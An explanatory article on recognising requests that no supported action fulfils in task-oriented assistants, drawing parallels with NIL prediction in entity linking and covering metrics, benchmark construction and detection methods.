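# Recognising when a user's request matches no supported action

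## What it means for a request to match no supported action

A task-oriented assistant is a program that carries out requests made in ordinary language, such as moving money, booking a flight or resetting a password. Its developers decide in advance what it can do for users, and each of these things is a supported action. In older systems, a supported action is an intent, a category such as "check balance" with a procedure behind it, and a classifier assigns each request to one of the categories. In systems that run on language models, it is usually a tool, a function with a name, a description and parameters that the model can call. Users can ask for anything, and a request that no supported action would fulfil is an unmatched request, which researchers on intent classification call an out-of-scope request. An assistant that does not recognise an unmatched request may carry out the closest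 supported action instead.

A bank's assistant might support four actions: check a balance, transfer money, freeze a card and order a replacement card. A customer writes, "Take back the transfer I made this morning." None of the four actions recalls a payment. "Transfer money" is the closest, since the request contains the word "transfer" and points to a payee, an amount and an account, which are the parameters that action needs. But running it would send the payee the money a second time. The request is a near miss: an unmatched request that closely resembles one a supported action would fulfil.

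Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, call requests that match no supported action inevitable, because most users do not know exactly what a system can do. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *ReIn*, make the same assumption in their formal model of a conversation, in which the user knows only part of what the system can do and phrases each request accordingly. Larson and colleagues give two reasons to catch these requests, which are to avoid taking the wrong action and to find out what to build next. For example, a bank whose customers keep asking to take back transfers has reason to add a fifth action.

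### Requests that are easily mistaken for unmatched ones

Four other situations also stop an assistant from simply acting, and each needs a different response.

| The customer writes | Situation | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| "Take back the transfer I made this morning" | No supported action fulfils the request | Decline and explain what is not possible |
| "Send £200 from my current account" | "Transfer money" fits, but the payee is missing | Ask for the payee |
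| "My card is gone, deal with it" | "Freeze a card" and "order a replacement card" both fit | Ask which one, or whether both |
| "Transfer £9,000 to this account" (the account is on a fraud list) | "Transfer money" fits, but bank policy forbids it | Refuse |
| "Thanks, that was quick" | The customer asks for no action | Reply |

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats missing details and ambiguity as separate problems. An instruction to send "the patient's record" without naming the patient is missing a detail, while "Clean up my Gmail" is ambiguous because it could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. In both cases, some answer from the user would lead to an action the system can perform. If no possible answer would, the request is unmatched, and a clarifying question only delays telling the user that the system can't help. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara,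 2025) makes language models choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, admitting that they cannot answer, and answering directly. In one example, a model that can search a database of student records is asked for the students' grades. Asking for a student number would not help, because no tool returns grades.

The test is limited because the wording of a request does not always show whether it matches a supported action. A customer who asks "Can you sort out this morning's transfer?" might have sent too little and want to send the rest, or might want the money back. Only the first request matches a supported action, so the assistant has to ask which one the customer means.

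Unmatched requests differ in how far they are from what the system does. Kim and colleagues distinguish three kinds, illustrated here with the bank example: an unsupported action in a supported area (taking back a transfer), an unsupported parameter of a supported action (a transfer in a currency the bank does not handle) and an unsupported domain (booking a hotel). An unsupported parameter is easy to confuse with a missing detail, but in this case the customer has supplied the detail and the action cannot accept it.

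Refusing a request on policy grounds is different from being unable to fulfil it. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sort refusals into these two categories. "Should not" covers law, privacy and the developer's instructions, among other grounds, while "cannot" includes missing skills and missing channels, such as an interface the model cannot call. They did not keep the categories mutually exclusive because one request can fall under both, as when a user asks for an obscene picture from a model that does not produce pictures. Adding functions can turn an unmatched request into a matched one, but it does not help with a request that policy forbids. An evaluation that counts every refusal as a success will also credit a cautious system with an awareness of its limits that it may not have.

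Designers decide whether to include conversation in the list of supported actions. Larson and colleagues include small talk among their ten supported domains, so "tell me a joke" has its own intent. The bank's assistant has no intent for small talk, but "I cannot do that" would still be an absurd reply to a customer who says thank you.

### The parallel with entity linking

A very similar problem arises in entity linking, the task of connecting a name or phrase in a text (a mention) to the knowledge base entry it refers to. *Neural Entity Linking* (Sevgili, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "Scott Young" in a report on a soccer game, which could refer to an American football player, a Welsh footballer or a writer. A typical system shortlists candidate entries, then ranks them by how well they fit the context. But knowledge bases are incomplete, so some mentions have no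 correct entry, and the system should label these NIL. Formally, the linker maps the set of mentions M to E ∪ {NIL}, where E is the set of entries. *Learn to Not Link* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that NIL is correct only when none of the candidates is.

The request corresponds to the mention, the action list to the knowledge base, and "no action" to NIL. The two tasks also share the same confusions. Zhu and colleagues use the term Missing Entity for cases such as a news item signed by a journalist called Peter Blackburn, when the knowledge base contains only a bishop, a politician and a badminton player of that name. These three entries are near misses in the same sense as "transfer money". Zhu and colleagues distinguish the Missing Entity from the Non-Entity Phrase, which refers to nothing that would normally have an entry. An example is "the householder" in a passage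 on Hindu family duties, although a film and a novel share the title. Such a phrase corresponds to the customer who says thank you. Methods for predicting NIL are therefore worth studying for anyone who builds an assistant.

The parallel breaks down in two places. First, an entry names one thing, and it is either the right thing or not, whereas an action can serve a goal partly. This problem is older than language models. Paolucci, Kawamura and colleagues (2002), in *Semantic Matching of Web Services Capabilities*, wanted software to find online services automatically, and considered it unrealistic to expect that a service exists which meets the need exactly. They defined four degrees of match:

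- *Exact*: the service offers what the request asks for, or a category directly above it. A request for sedans matches a service that sells cars.
- *Plug-in*: the service advertises something much broader. A seller of vehicles can probably supply a station wagon, but there is no commitment to every type.
- *Subsumes*: the request is broader than the offer. Someone who wants vehicles in general finds a seller of cars, and has to look elsewhere for the rest.
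- *Fail*: neither concept includes the other.

Skoutas, Simitsis and Sellis describe a scheme with a further degree of match for offers and requests that merely overlap, and observe that exact matches are often rare while partial ones can be very numerous. The bank's assistant will also encounter partial matches. If a customer writes "Stop all payments from my account", the action "freeze a card" would stop card payments but not standing orders. Under a strict definition, this request is unmatched. The assistant may still offer to freeze the card, provided it makes clear that this is only part of what the customer wanted. Paolucci and colleagues let the requester choose how strict the matching should be. Stricter matching produces fewer wrong matches but misses more useful ones.

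Second, actions can be combined. "Make sure nobody can use my lost card, and get me a new one" fits no single action on the bank's list, but freezing the card and then ordering a replacement fulfils it. A system should therefore check whether any sequence of supported actions reaches the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition from automated planning. A plan is valid if each action is possible when it is executed and the final state satisfies the goal, and a task is unsolvable if no valid plan exists. Four actions already give 1,024 sequences of length five, so a system cannot always tell whether a request can be met by checking each action on its own.

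Combinations of tools also make it harder to know whether a request is unmatched. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent whose forwarding tool is broken can still read an email and send its contents with another tool, and should do so. For the same reason, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* that removing one tool from an assistant does not guarantee that a task becomes impossible. They had three models solve the same tasks and removed only the tools that appeared in every successful run. Human reviewers then checked 283 of the resulting tasks and confirmed that slightly over 94% were impossible, so some of the supposedly unmatched requests still had a solution.

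### Counting the errors

An assistant that decides whether to act can go wrong in two ways. Acting on an unmatched request, such as sending a second payment when the customer wanted the first one back, is a false acceptance. Declining a request that a supported action would have fulfilled, such as an ordinary transfer, is a false rejection. (Freezing a card when the customer asked for a balance is an error of a different kind: the assistant was right to act and picked the wrong action.)

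Suppose the bank's assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are unmatched. It declines 80 requests, 60 of which are unmatched, so it makes 40 false acceptances and 20 false rejections. Precision is the share of declined requests that were unmatched, 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of unmatched requests that the assistant declined, 60 out of 100, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, twice their product divided by their sum, which here is about 67%. It is closer to the lower figure than to the higher one, so a system needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

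Comparing these measures across publications requires care because they depend on what counts as a positive. In the calculation above, a positive is a request that the assistant declines. For Paolucci and colleagues, a positive is a match, so their false positives are false acceptances. Cheng and colleagues report a "False Continue Rate", the share of impossible tasks that an agent continues to attempt, which equals 100% minus recall. It ranged from 23.5% to 73.9% across nine models.

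Larson and colleagues prioritise recall because, they argue, a false acceptance produces a completely wrong response, while after a false rejection the user can try again or learn what the system covers. This seems right for a bank transfer, but less clearly so when a refusal can itself cause harm, for example when the customer is trying to freeze a stolen card.

Overall accuracy can hide a system's failure to recognise unsolvable tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran 1,800 episodes, 360 of them on unsolvable tasks. The systems correctly declared a task unsolvable in 32 episodes and wrongly in one, which gives a precision of 97%, a recall of 9% and an F1 of about 16%. Their accuracy in deciding whether to give up was still 82%, barely better than the 80% a system would score by never giving up.

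### Best available and good enough

Most systems attach a confidence score to their choice, which is supposed to be higher when the choice is more likely to be right. Even a good ranking of the actions doesn't show whether any of them matches the request, because some action always ranks first. Many classifiers also divide a total probability of 100% among the actions on their list. For the request to take back a transfer, "transfer money" might receive 90% simply because checking a balance and the two card actions fit even worse. That figure reflects how "transfer money" compares with the three alternatives. It assumes that one of the four is correct, when the system still needs to determine whether any of them is.

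To decide whether a request matches any supported action, a system needs a standard that does not depend on how the candidates compare with each other. This is usually a threshold, a confidence score below which the system does not act. The rule in Zhu and colleagues covers both whether any candidate is good enough and which one is best. Their models score each candidate entry separately between 0 and 1, so all the scores can be low at once. If at least one candidate reaches 0.5, the system takes the highest; if none does, it returns NIL. A higher threshold generally means that the system acts on fewer requests (lower coverage), in the hope of fewer errors among those it acts on (lower selective risk).

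Entity linking becomes harder when a system must also decide whether any entry matches. The faster version of BLINK, a widely used entity linker, linked 82.6% of mentions correctly on the AIDA dataset when every mention had an entry. Zhu and colleagues found that its accuracy was 65.0% when NIL, meaning no matching entry, was a possible answer. In that setting, its accuracy on mentions that did have an entry was 64.5%, which suggests that many of the new errors were false rejections. Intent classifiers tested by Larson and colleagues often made the opposite error, accepting requests they should have rejected. The best one assigned at least 96% of supported requests correctly, but none recognised more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones.

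Even in more capable models, the ability to carry out feasible tasks remains separate from the ability to decline impossible ones. Liu and colleagues gave 17 language models, the newest from spring 2026, pairs of nearly identical tasks, one to carry out and one to decline. The models correctly carried out 80.6% of the first kind and declined 59.1% of the second, and success on one half of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other (an average correlation of −0.10). Of the nine models Cheng and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the largest share of feasible tasks, 59.6%, but continued with 54.6% of the impossible ones. GPT-5.5 completed 51.1% of the feasible tasks and continued with 23.5% of the impossible ones.

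The 59.1% also covers missing details, contradictory instructions and risky actions, so it is not a figure for unmatched requests alone. Insufficient tools were the easiest of the eight situations that Liu and colleagues tested. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, declined every impossible version of the tasks they could otherwise complete. This is far from the 9% in the planning experiments of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues. The four models there included the small and older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that a system can detect a missing tool by checking the list of tools, whereas in the planning tasks every action is present and the system has to work out that no sequence of them reaches the goal.

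## Building a test set of requests that have no correct action

Testing whether an assistant recognises unmatched requests takes examples for which the right answer is "none", but ordinary data often lacks them. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) point out in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* that BANKING77, a widely used collection of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 intents, contains no such requests. "None" is also the hardest label to get right, because the labeller has to rule out every action on the list and every useful combination of actions, whereas confirming a match only takes finding one action that fulfils the request. Methods that take less work skip part of that check, which causes many of their wrong labels.

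### Labelling by hand

The most direct method is to collect real requests and ask people who know the action list to mark the ones that no listed action would fulfil. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal the Unknown*, compare three ways of making such data for entity linking and describe this one as labour-intensive. But it finds unmatched cases that nobody had thought of.

The labels depend on what the guidelines count as being on the list. In ShARe/CLEF 2013, a set of hand-labelled hospital notes, about 30% of the mentions are NIL, meaning they have no match on the list. The task covered only disorders, so "soft tissue swelling", which the medical vocabulary lists as a finding, counted as NIL. Similarly, a bank must decide before labelling starts whether, for example, telling a customer the branch opening hours is a supported action.

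Zhu and colleagues built their dataset, NEL, to test NIL prediction. They started from ambiguous names because they assumed that a name shared by several entries is more likely to also refer to something outside the knowledge base. They took 1,000 entities that share a name with others from the 2021 English Wikipedia, excluding any that was the intended meaning more than half the time. For each name, they sampled five passages where it was a hyperlink and five where it was plain text, for a total of about 10,000 passages.

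Three annotators without specialist training read each passage alongside the candidate entries, 3.8 per name on average, and chose one entry or NIL. They agreed on 94.61% of the items, and an expert decided the rest. To imitate entities too new to have an entry, Zhu and colleagues then deleted the correct entry from the candidates for a random 10% of the items that had one, which made NIL the right answer.

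The finished dataset has 9,924 items. Of these, 6,593 have a correct entry and 3,331, or 33.57%, are NIL. Missing entities, such as the journalist Peter Blackburn, make up 17% of the NIL items, and phrases that name no entity, such as "the householder", make up 83%. (Deleting 10% of the correct entries should have produced some 730 missing entities, which is already more than 17% of 3,331, so the published split may describe the data before that step.)

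These counts also show why the annotators were necessary. At most 5,000 items came from hyperlinked passages, so at least 1,593 of the items with a correct entry came from passages without a link. That is close to a third of the unlinked passages, and treating a missing link as proof of NIL would have mislabelled them. Heist and Paulheim (2023), in *NASTyLinker*, needed labels for millions of items in Wikipedia's lists and tables, and made the related assumption that if one item in a list has a link, every item that could have one does. They caution that they do not know how many of the resulting NIL labels are wrong.

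NEL has its own bias. A third of its items are NIL, but its builders set that share by choosing which passages to include and what to delete, so it doesn't estimate how often NIL occurs in ordinary text. Most of the NIL items are also like the customer who says thank you, and few are like the customer who wants a transfer back, so a linker could do well on NEL mainly by telling names from ordinary phrases.

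Human labels can also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues re-examined 300 randomly chosen NIL labels in AIDA, an older dataset of news stories, and found many mentions that should have had a link. In a story that begins "EU rejects German call", for example, "EU" is labelled NIL, although the European Union has an entry. They give the error rate as about 10% in the main text, but their appendix lists 50 errors out of 300, or 17%. The higher figure better fits their breakdown of the sample, in which 73% of the labels were for missing entities and 10% were for phrases that name no entity. At either rate, a linker evaluated on AIDA will lose marks for some correct answers.

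### Deleting actions from the list

Pruning starts from data in which every request has a correct action. The tester deletes some actions and relabels the requests that pointed to them as "none". This takes almost no effort, and the tester controls how many unmatched requests there are. Dong and colleagues deleted 10% of the entries in a medical knowledge base, which left 7% to 10% of the mentions with no matching entry (NIL). Deleting 20% raised that to between 17% and 21%. *Beyond the Known* (2024) follows a standard version from intent classification research, keeping 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents and treating the rest as out of scope.

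Suppose the bank has 1,000 labelled requests, 250 for each of its four actions. The tester deletes "freeze a card" and relabels its 250 requests as "none". The remaining actions are checking a balance, transferring money and ordering a replacement card, which also cancels the old card.

| Request formerly labelled "freeze a card" | Does a remaining action serve it? | Correct new label |
|---|---|---|
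| "Lock my card until Monday, I think it's at my sister's" | No, a replacement would cancel the card for good | None |
| "Someone stole my card, make sure it stops working" | Yes, ordering a replacement cancels it | Order a replacement card |
| "My card is gone, deal with it" | Yes | Order a replacement card |
| "Someone has my card, protect my money" | Partly, if the customer can move the balance to another account | None, under a strict definition |

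If 50 of the 250 requests are like the second and third, the automatic relabelling is wrong for those 50. An assistant that handles every request correctly will then decline 200 of the 250 and appear to have a recall of 80%, while one that declines everything will appear to have 100%.

The same overlap exists in real data. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023) quotes a customer who needs to talk to an assistant about a retirement account. The correct intent is "agent", but "retirement account" fits nearly as well. If a tester deleted "agent" and relabelled this request as "none", "retirement account" would still be a reasonable answer. The paper itself holds out intents at random until they account for about 25% of the training data.

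Zhang and colleagues chose five of 15 banking intents to hold out because they closely resemble some of the other ten. For example, they removed "freeze account" and "transfer" but kept "report fraud" and "account blocked". This produces much better near misses than random deletion. It also raises the risk of wrong labels, because the more closely a deleted action resembles a remaining one, the more likely the remaining one can handle the request.

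The number of deleted actions also affects the scores. On the three usual splits of BANKING77, one configuration in *DROID* (2025) had an F1 for unknown requests of 94.5% with a quarter of the intents kept, 88.9% with half and 85.8% with three quarters. Part of this decline occurs because a smaller share of the test requests is unknown when more intents are kept. If requests are spread evenly over the intents, a system that declines everything has an F1 of about 86% with a quarter of the intents kept and 40% with three quarters. Scores from different splits are therefore not comparable.

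Deleting an action also requires removing its examples from the classifier's training data and any mention of it from the other tools' descriptions. Even then, every unmatched request in the test asks for something the bank once thought worth building, so the test leaves out requests for actions that were never on the list, such as taking back a transfer.

### Using an older version of the list

With versioning, the tester labels requests against the current list of actions and tests the system with an older list, so that requests for anything added in between have no match. *NILK* (Iurshina, Pan and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to Wikidata, the knowledge base that accompanies Wikipedia. It labels a mention NIL if the entity appears in a 2021 copy of Wikidata but not in a 2017 copy. It also records the 2021 identifier of each NIL mention, so a tester knows which entity is missing and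 can tell whether two mentions refer to the same one. The dataset contains more than 107 million mentions, far more than anyone could label by hand.

Dong and colleagues used a 2014 version of UMLS, a large medical vocabulary, to test on abstracts that annotators had labelled with the 2017 version. "Curry-Jones syndrome", for example, was added between the two. They consider versioning more realistic than pruning because new concepts emerge over time. About 6% of the apparent additions had been merged with a concept in the older version, so Dong and colleagues filtered them out. Similarly, if a bank renames "freeze a card" to "lock a card", the action looks new but isn't. Comparing names would also miss an action that changes but keeps its name, such as "transfer money" starting to accept foreign currencies.

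The method takes little labour but requires dated copies of the list. The entries added later are also not a representative sample of what was missing. Heist and Paulheim suspect that the NIL entities in NILK are more popular than most, since someone later chose to add them. These entities average 4.6 mentions each, compared with an estimated 1.7 for the missing entities in Wikipedia's lists. A bank similarly tends to add the actions that customers request most often, so a test built from dated copies of its list will leave out rare requests and those it never intends to support.

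The share of NIL cases varies enormously from one dataset to the next:

| Data | Origin of the NIL cases | Share of mentions that are NIL |
|---|---|---|
| NILK | Versioning | About 1.5% |
| Medical abstracts, 2014 vocabulary | Versioning | 4–5% |
| Medical abstracts, 10% of entries deleted | Pruning | 7–10% |
| Medical abstracts, 20% of entries deleted | Pruning | 17–21% |
| AIDA | Labelling by hand | 20% |
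| ShARe/CLEF 2013 | Labelling by hand | About 30% |
| NEL | Labelling by hand, plus deletions | 34% |
| Unlinked items in Wikipedia's lists | Estimate by Heist and Paulheim's linker | About 70% |

The last figure is high because it covers only items without a link. But the three rows for medical abstracts use the same collection of texts, and their figures differ only because the testers made the NIL cases in different ways.

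### Unrelated requests and written near misses

Pairing a list of actions with requests meant for another service takes even less work. Zhang and colleagues tested their banking classifiers on the general out-of-scope requests that Larson and colleagues had collected. They read 100 of these requests and found that four were about banking and none were about credit cards.

Requests unrelated to the supported actions are easy to recognise. Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on five examples per banking intent. It detected 97.0% of unrelated requests but only 78.4% of requests from held-out banking intents. A test set built by pairing requests with action lists at random would have measured only the first figure. Random pairing can also mislabel requests as having no correct action when the list includes a general tool such as web search, which can serve a large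 share of requests on any subject.

Writing near misses takes more effort. Someone who knows the bank's list can think of requests that share its vocabulary but are for something else, such as freezing a mortgage rate or ordering a replacement PIN. A language model can produce them in bulk, but it may reword a request without changing what the user wants. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) describes prompting GPT-4 to negate a question about whether an airline restricts carry-on bags. GPT-4 produced a question about whether there were *no* restrictions, which is the same request. The researchers then wrote several negated intents by hand for each original intent and told the model to rewrite the request to fit one of them.

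A tester should first choose an unmatched goal, check it against the whole action list, and only then ask a model for different ways to phrase it. Checking the goal once covers all its phrasings, as long as none of them asks for a supported action. However, this method tests only the confusions the tester imagined. Generated requests may also share a style that reveals that they are unmatched, so it is safer to generate the matched requests in the same way.

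### Taking something away from a solvable task

For assistants that call tools, testers can start from a task that a model has already completed and remove something it needs. At the bank, that could be:

- a tool, such as the one that freezes cards;
- a parameter, such as the currency of a transfer, so that a request to send euros no longer has a match;
- part of a result, such as the pending payments that a balance check used to return.

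*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) adds two more variants: rewriting the request to depend on private information the model cannot access, and withholding an image the task refers to.

An assistant can see from the list of tools that a tool or parameter is missing, but it can only discover a missing result by making a call. The scoring must therefore not penalise an assistant that checks the balance and then reports that it cannot see pending payments. Liu and colleagues separate tools that look up or verify something from tools that change something. In tasks that ask for a change, they count only relevant calls to tools that change something as acting. They also grade the final reply, because an assistant may stop without telling the user, or make the change and then say that it declined.

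The original task shows that the request was sound before the tool was removed, but it doesn't show that the tool was essential. Cheng and colleagues removed only the tools common to all successful runs, turning 2,327 tasks into 1,036 supposedly impossible ones. Their reviewers rejected 15 of those they checked. In eight of the 15, a remaining tool could do the same job. For instance, one task had lost its dictionary but still had an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two, the request already contained the information that the missing tool would have looked up. The reviewers gave no clear reason for the other five. When three models all use the dictionary, a tester can easily mistake their shared tendency for a requirement of the task.

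A model may also need no tool. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 cases in which a model had delivered a result for an impossible task, and in 91 it had written an answer without using any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from public test sets. These cases count as failures because the instructions forbade models to replace a missing tool with their own knowledge. Without that rule, a correct answer from memory, such as a definition, would serve the user. Testers have to decide whether the system may answer from memory and tell it so in the instructions.

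*Agent Planning Benchmark* handles substitutes differently, by having the request state that the removed tool must be used. The "none" label is then much more likely to be correct, but few customers name the tool they want the bank to use. Naming the tool also makes the test easier, because a system can pass by checking whether that tool is on the list.

### A checklist

1. **Include hard near misses.** Write or collect some for every supported action, covering unsupported actions, unsupported parameters and partial matches. Report their results separately from those on unrelated requests, because an average of the two depends mostly on the mix.

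2. **Use a realistic share of unmatched requests.** Label a random sample of the assistant's own traffic by hand to find out what that share is. If it is 2%, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about 20 unmatched requests, too few to measure recall with any precision. A separate, larger set can supply the recall figure, while the random sample supplies the share. Even with 263 pairs of tasks, the uncertainty in Liu and colleagues' main score is about 5.5 percentage points either way.

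3. **Add matched controls to catch over-refusal.** For each unmatched request, include a nearly identical one that the assistant should carry out. "Repeat the transfer I made this morning" is a good partner for "Take back the transfer I made this morning". Liu and colleagues give credit only when a system gets both halves of a pair right, so always acting and always refusing both score 0%, and guessing at random scores at most 25% on average. The two best models in their test were practically level, at 59.5% and 59.4%, but for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and declined 65.4% of the others, while the figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 76.5% and 79.0%. It is therefore worth reporting each half as well. Another useful control comes from *Agent Planning Benchmark*, which replaces a broken tool with an equivalent under a different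 name, so that giving up is the wrong response.

4. **Have someone else check every "none" label.** The reviewer should try to fulfil the request with the remaining actions, alone and in sequence, and should not be the person who built the test. Liu and colleagues gave a similar job to a language model from a different family than the one that wrote the tasks, with instructions to look for counterexamples. Three human annotators then rated 94%, 96% and 98% of 100 sampled pairs as well designed. Another check is possible once systems have taken the test. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares the automatic verdict on a run with an expert's judgement of the full record of what the system did. The runs to read first are those in which several good systems chose the same action for a request labelled "none", since they may have found one that the tester overlooked.

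## Four ways to detect a mention with no entry in the knowledge base

Most entity linkers first retrieve a shortlist of candidates, usually tens or hundreds, and then score each one against the context. A knowledge base can hold millions of entries, so comparing all of them closely with every mention would take too long.

BLINK uses the language model BERT for both stages. For retrieval, a bi-encoder turns the mention and its surrounding text into one vector (a list of numbers) and each entry's name and description into another. The dot product of two vectors measures how similar they are. An entry's vector does not depend on the mention, so the linker can compute all the entry vectors in advance and then look up the nearest ones. For scoring, a cross-encoder takes the mention, its context and one candidate's description as a single text and outputs a score. This is slower because the model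 runs once per candidate, but it can compare details of the context with details of the description.

The correct entry can be missing from the shortlist because the knowledge base has no such entry or because retrieval missed it. *Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate problems. In both cases every candidate on the shortlist is wrong, but NIL is the right answer only when the entry does not exist. Dong and colleagues give an example from a hospital note about a drug that "decreased HR", meaning heart rate. The correct entry is "bradycardia", but one version of BLINK did not retrieve it. Its best candidate, a type of heart murmur, scored very low, so the linker returned NIL. An assistant with four actions can score all of them, but one with thousands of tools needs a shortlist and can wrongly reject a request because retrieval missed the matching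 tool.

Sevgili and colleagues list four common ways to predict NIL, the label for a mention with no entry in the knowledge base. A linker can return NIL when retrieval finds no candidates, when the best candidate's score is too low, when NIL is included as an extra candidate and ranks first, or when a separate classifier rejects the link.

### No candidate found

The simplest rule returns NIL when the shortlist is empty. Burman, Jayapal and colleagues (2012), in *USFD at KBP 2011*, used this rule as the first check in a system they entered in TAC, an evaluation organised by the US standards agency NIST. To build the shortlist, they collected alternative names for each entity from Wikipedia's links, redirects and disambiguation pages, and searched the knowledge base for them.

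This rule needs no examples of NIL, only a good stock of alternative names. It can work very well when writers use regular terms. One system that Dong and colleagues tested applies a series of handwritten rules for medical language and returns NIL if none leads to an entry. On the hospital notes of ShARe/CLEF 2013, its F1 for NIL was 88.5%. On a sample of Wikipedia text from NILK, it still found 86.7% of the NIL mentions, but its precision was only 6.6%. About 14 of every 15 mentions it declared NIL had an entry that the rules failed to find.

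The opposite error happens when several entities share a name. A search for "Peter Blackburn" returns three namesakes of the journalist, so the list is not empty. With vector retrieval, the list is never empty, because a search for the 20 nearest entries returns 20 however far away they are.

Filters can remove some implausible candidates. Graciotti, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking*, quote a sentence from 1824 about a quartet "from Naumann", a name for which Wikipedia lists over 30 possible entities. Their linker discards candidates with the wrong type or impossible dates, such as anyone born after 1824, before it decides whether to return NIL. This depends on the knowledge base having the right types and dates. Santini, van Erp and Alam (2026), in *It's All About the Confidence*, caution that a similar filter in an earlier system may have caused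 it to miss correct entries.

### A score below a threshold

When retrieval does return candidates, the linker can require the best one to reach a minimum score. Burman and colleagues compared this rule with one that required a minimum lead over the second-best candidate. Using scores from Lucene, a text search engine, their system linked a mention if the best score was above 5.9 under the first rule, and if the lead was above 0.16 under the second. They set both thresholds with the help of a simple classifier trained on data from 2010 to predict whether the top candidate was correct.

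| Test data | F1 for NIL, threshold on the best score | F1 for NIL, threshold on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| TAC 2009 | 68.3% | 59.4% |
| TAC 2010 | 76.5% | 60.1% |
| TAC 2011 | 70.6% | 39.7% |

The lead rule gave worse results in all three years. In the 2011 data, its NIL answers had a precision of 54.7%, hardly better than random guessing, since half of the mentions were NIL. It also missed more than two thirds of the NIL mentions, because a wrong candidate was well ahead of the next one.

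The lead rule can also reject a good match. Santini and colleagues point out that Wikidata has separate entries for Apollo and Phoebus, although both are names of the same Greek god. If a linker gave both entries a high score, neither would lead by much, and the rule would return NIL.

### Why a normalised score hides a poor fit

Many newer linkers divide 100% among the candidates, as many intent classifiers do among the actions. They turn the raw scores s₁ to sₖ of the k candidates into probabilities with the softmax function:

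P(candidate i) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₖ))

Suppose a linker scores four candidates for each of two mentions. One candidate fits the first mention well. All four fit the second badly, but one is less bad than the others.

| | Raw scores | Best candidate, normalised across the four | Best candidate, scored independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mention | 2, −3, −3, −3 | 98% | 88% |
| Second mention | −1, −6, −6, −6 | 98% | 27% |

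Each raw score of the second mention is 3 lower than that of the first. This divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, about 20, so the result does not change. A normalised score depends only on the differences between candidates' raw scores, so a threshold on it is a version of the lead rule. With two candidates, the two rules are equivalent, and requiring a probability of 95% is the same as requiring a lead of 2.94 in the raw scores.

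The last column shows the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), applied to each raw score separately. Zhu and colleagues score pairs of mentions and candidates this way. With their threshold of 0.5, the linker would link the first mention and return NIL for the second.

The raw scores of a linker trained with softmax are not enough to detect a NIL mention. Adding the same amount to all the scores of one mention leaves the softmax training loss unchanged, so this training does not put the scores of different mentions on a common scale. Zhu and colleagues instead train the model on each pair of mention and candidate as a separate yes-or-no question. The answer is "no" for every pair with a NIL mention, so the model can learn to give every candidate on a list a low score.

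Dong and colleagues report several wrong links with normalised scores close to 100%. In one medical abstract, BLINK linked a NIL mention to "hyperglycemia" with a score of 1.000, against a threshold of 0.80. In a passage about the asteroid Davidskillman, it linked a NIL mention to the entry "DAVID" with a score of 0.980. Another version of BLINK linked the television series *Rainbow Brite* to the film *Rainbow Brite and the Star Stealer* with a score of 1.000. Raising the threshold would not have prevented the links with a score of 1.000. One of the reported errors is debatable, because the linker matched "PEA arrest" to "electromechanical dissociation", an older name for pulseless electrical activity (PEA).

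The best threshold also varies with the data. For the same linker, Dong and colleagues' thresholds ranged from 0.45 on the NILK sample to 0.95 on the hospital notes. Anyone who uses this method therefore needs labelled examples from their own data, including NIL mentions, to choose the threshold.

### Results with independent scores

A linker that scores each candidate independently can reject them all, but it may not do so when it should. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested several linkers on their own dataset, NEL, and on the news stories of AIDA. The table shows accuracy separately for mentions with an entry (linkable) and mentions without one.

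| Linker | NEL, linkable | NEL, NIL | AIDA, linkable | AIDA, NIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK bi-encoder | 72.3% | 88.6% | 64.5% | 69.6% |
| BLINK cross-encoder | 84.1% | 88.9% | 83.1% | 45.2% |
| Cross-encoder with entity types | 87.0% | 89.2% | 84.4% | 58.5% |

On AIDA, the BLINK cross-encoder was much better than the bi-encoder at linking, but it also linked 55% of the mentions that had no entry (NIL mentions). At most 17% of the AIDA NIL labels that were checked were wrong, so labelling errors can explain only part of this. A more likely reason for the gap between the datasets is that NIL mentions are mostly ordinary phrases in NEL but mostly missing entities in AIDA, and missing entities often have namesakes in the knowledge base. The cross-encoder's overall accuracy on AIDA was still 79.6% because, judging from the separate figures, only about 9% of the test mentions were NIL.

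Type information helped detect missing entities. The linker in the last row also predicts the types of the mention and each candidate, such as film or person, and gives the similarity of these types half the weight in the final score. One test passage lists films, including *Home Before Dark* from 1997. The knowledge base had no entry for the film, only for an album of the same name. Zhu and colleagues compared four linkers on this passage, and only the cross-encoder with types returned NIL, while the other three chose the album.

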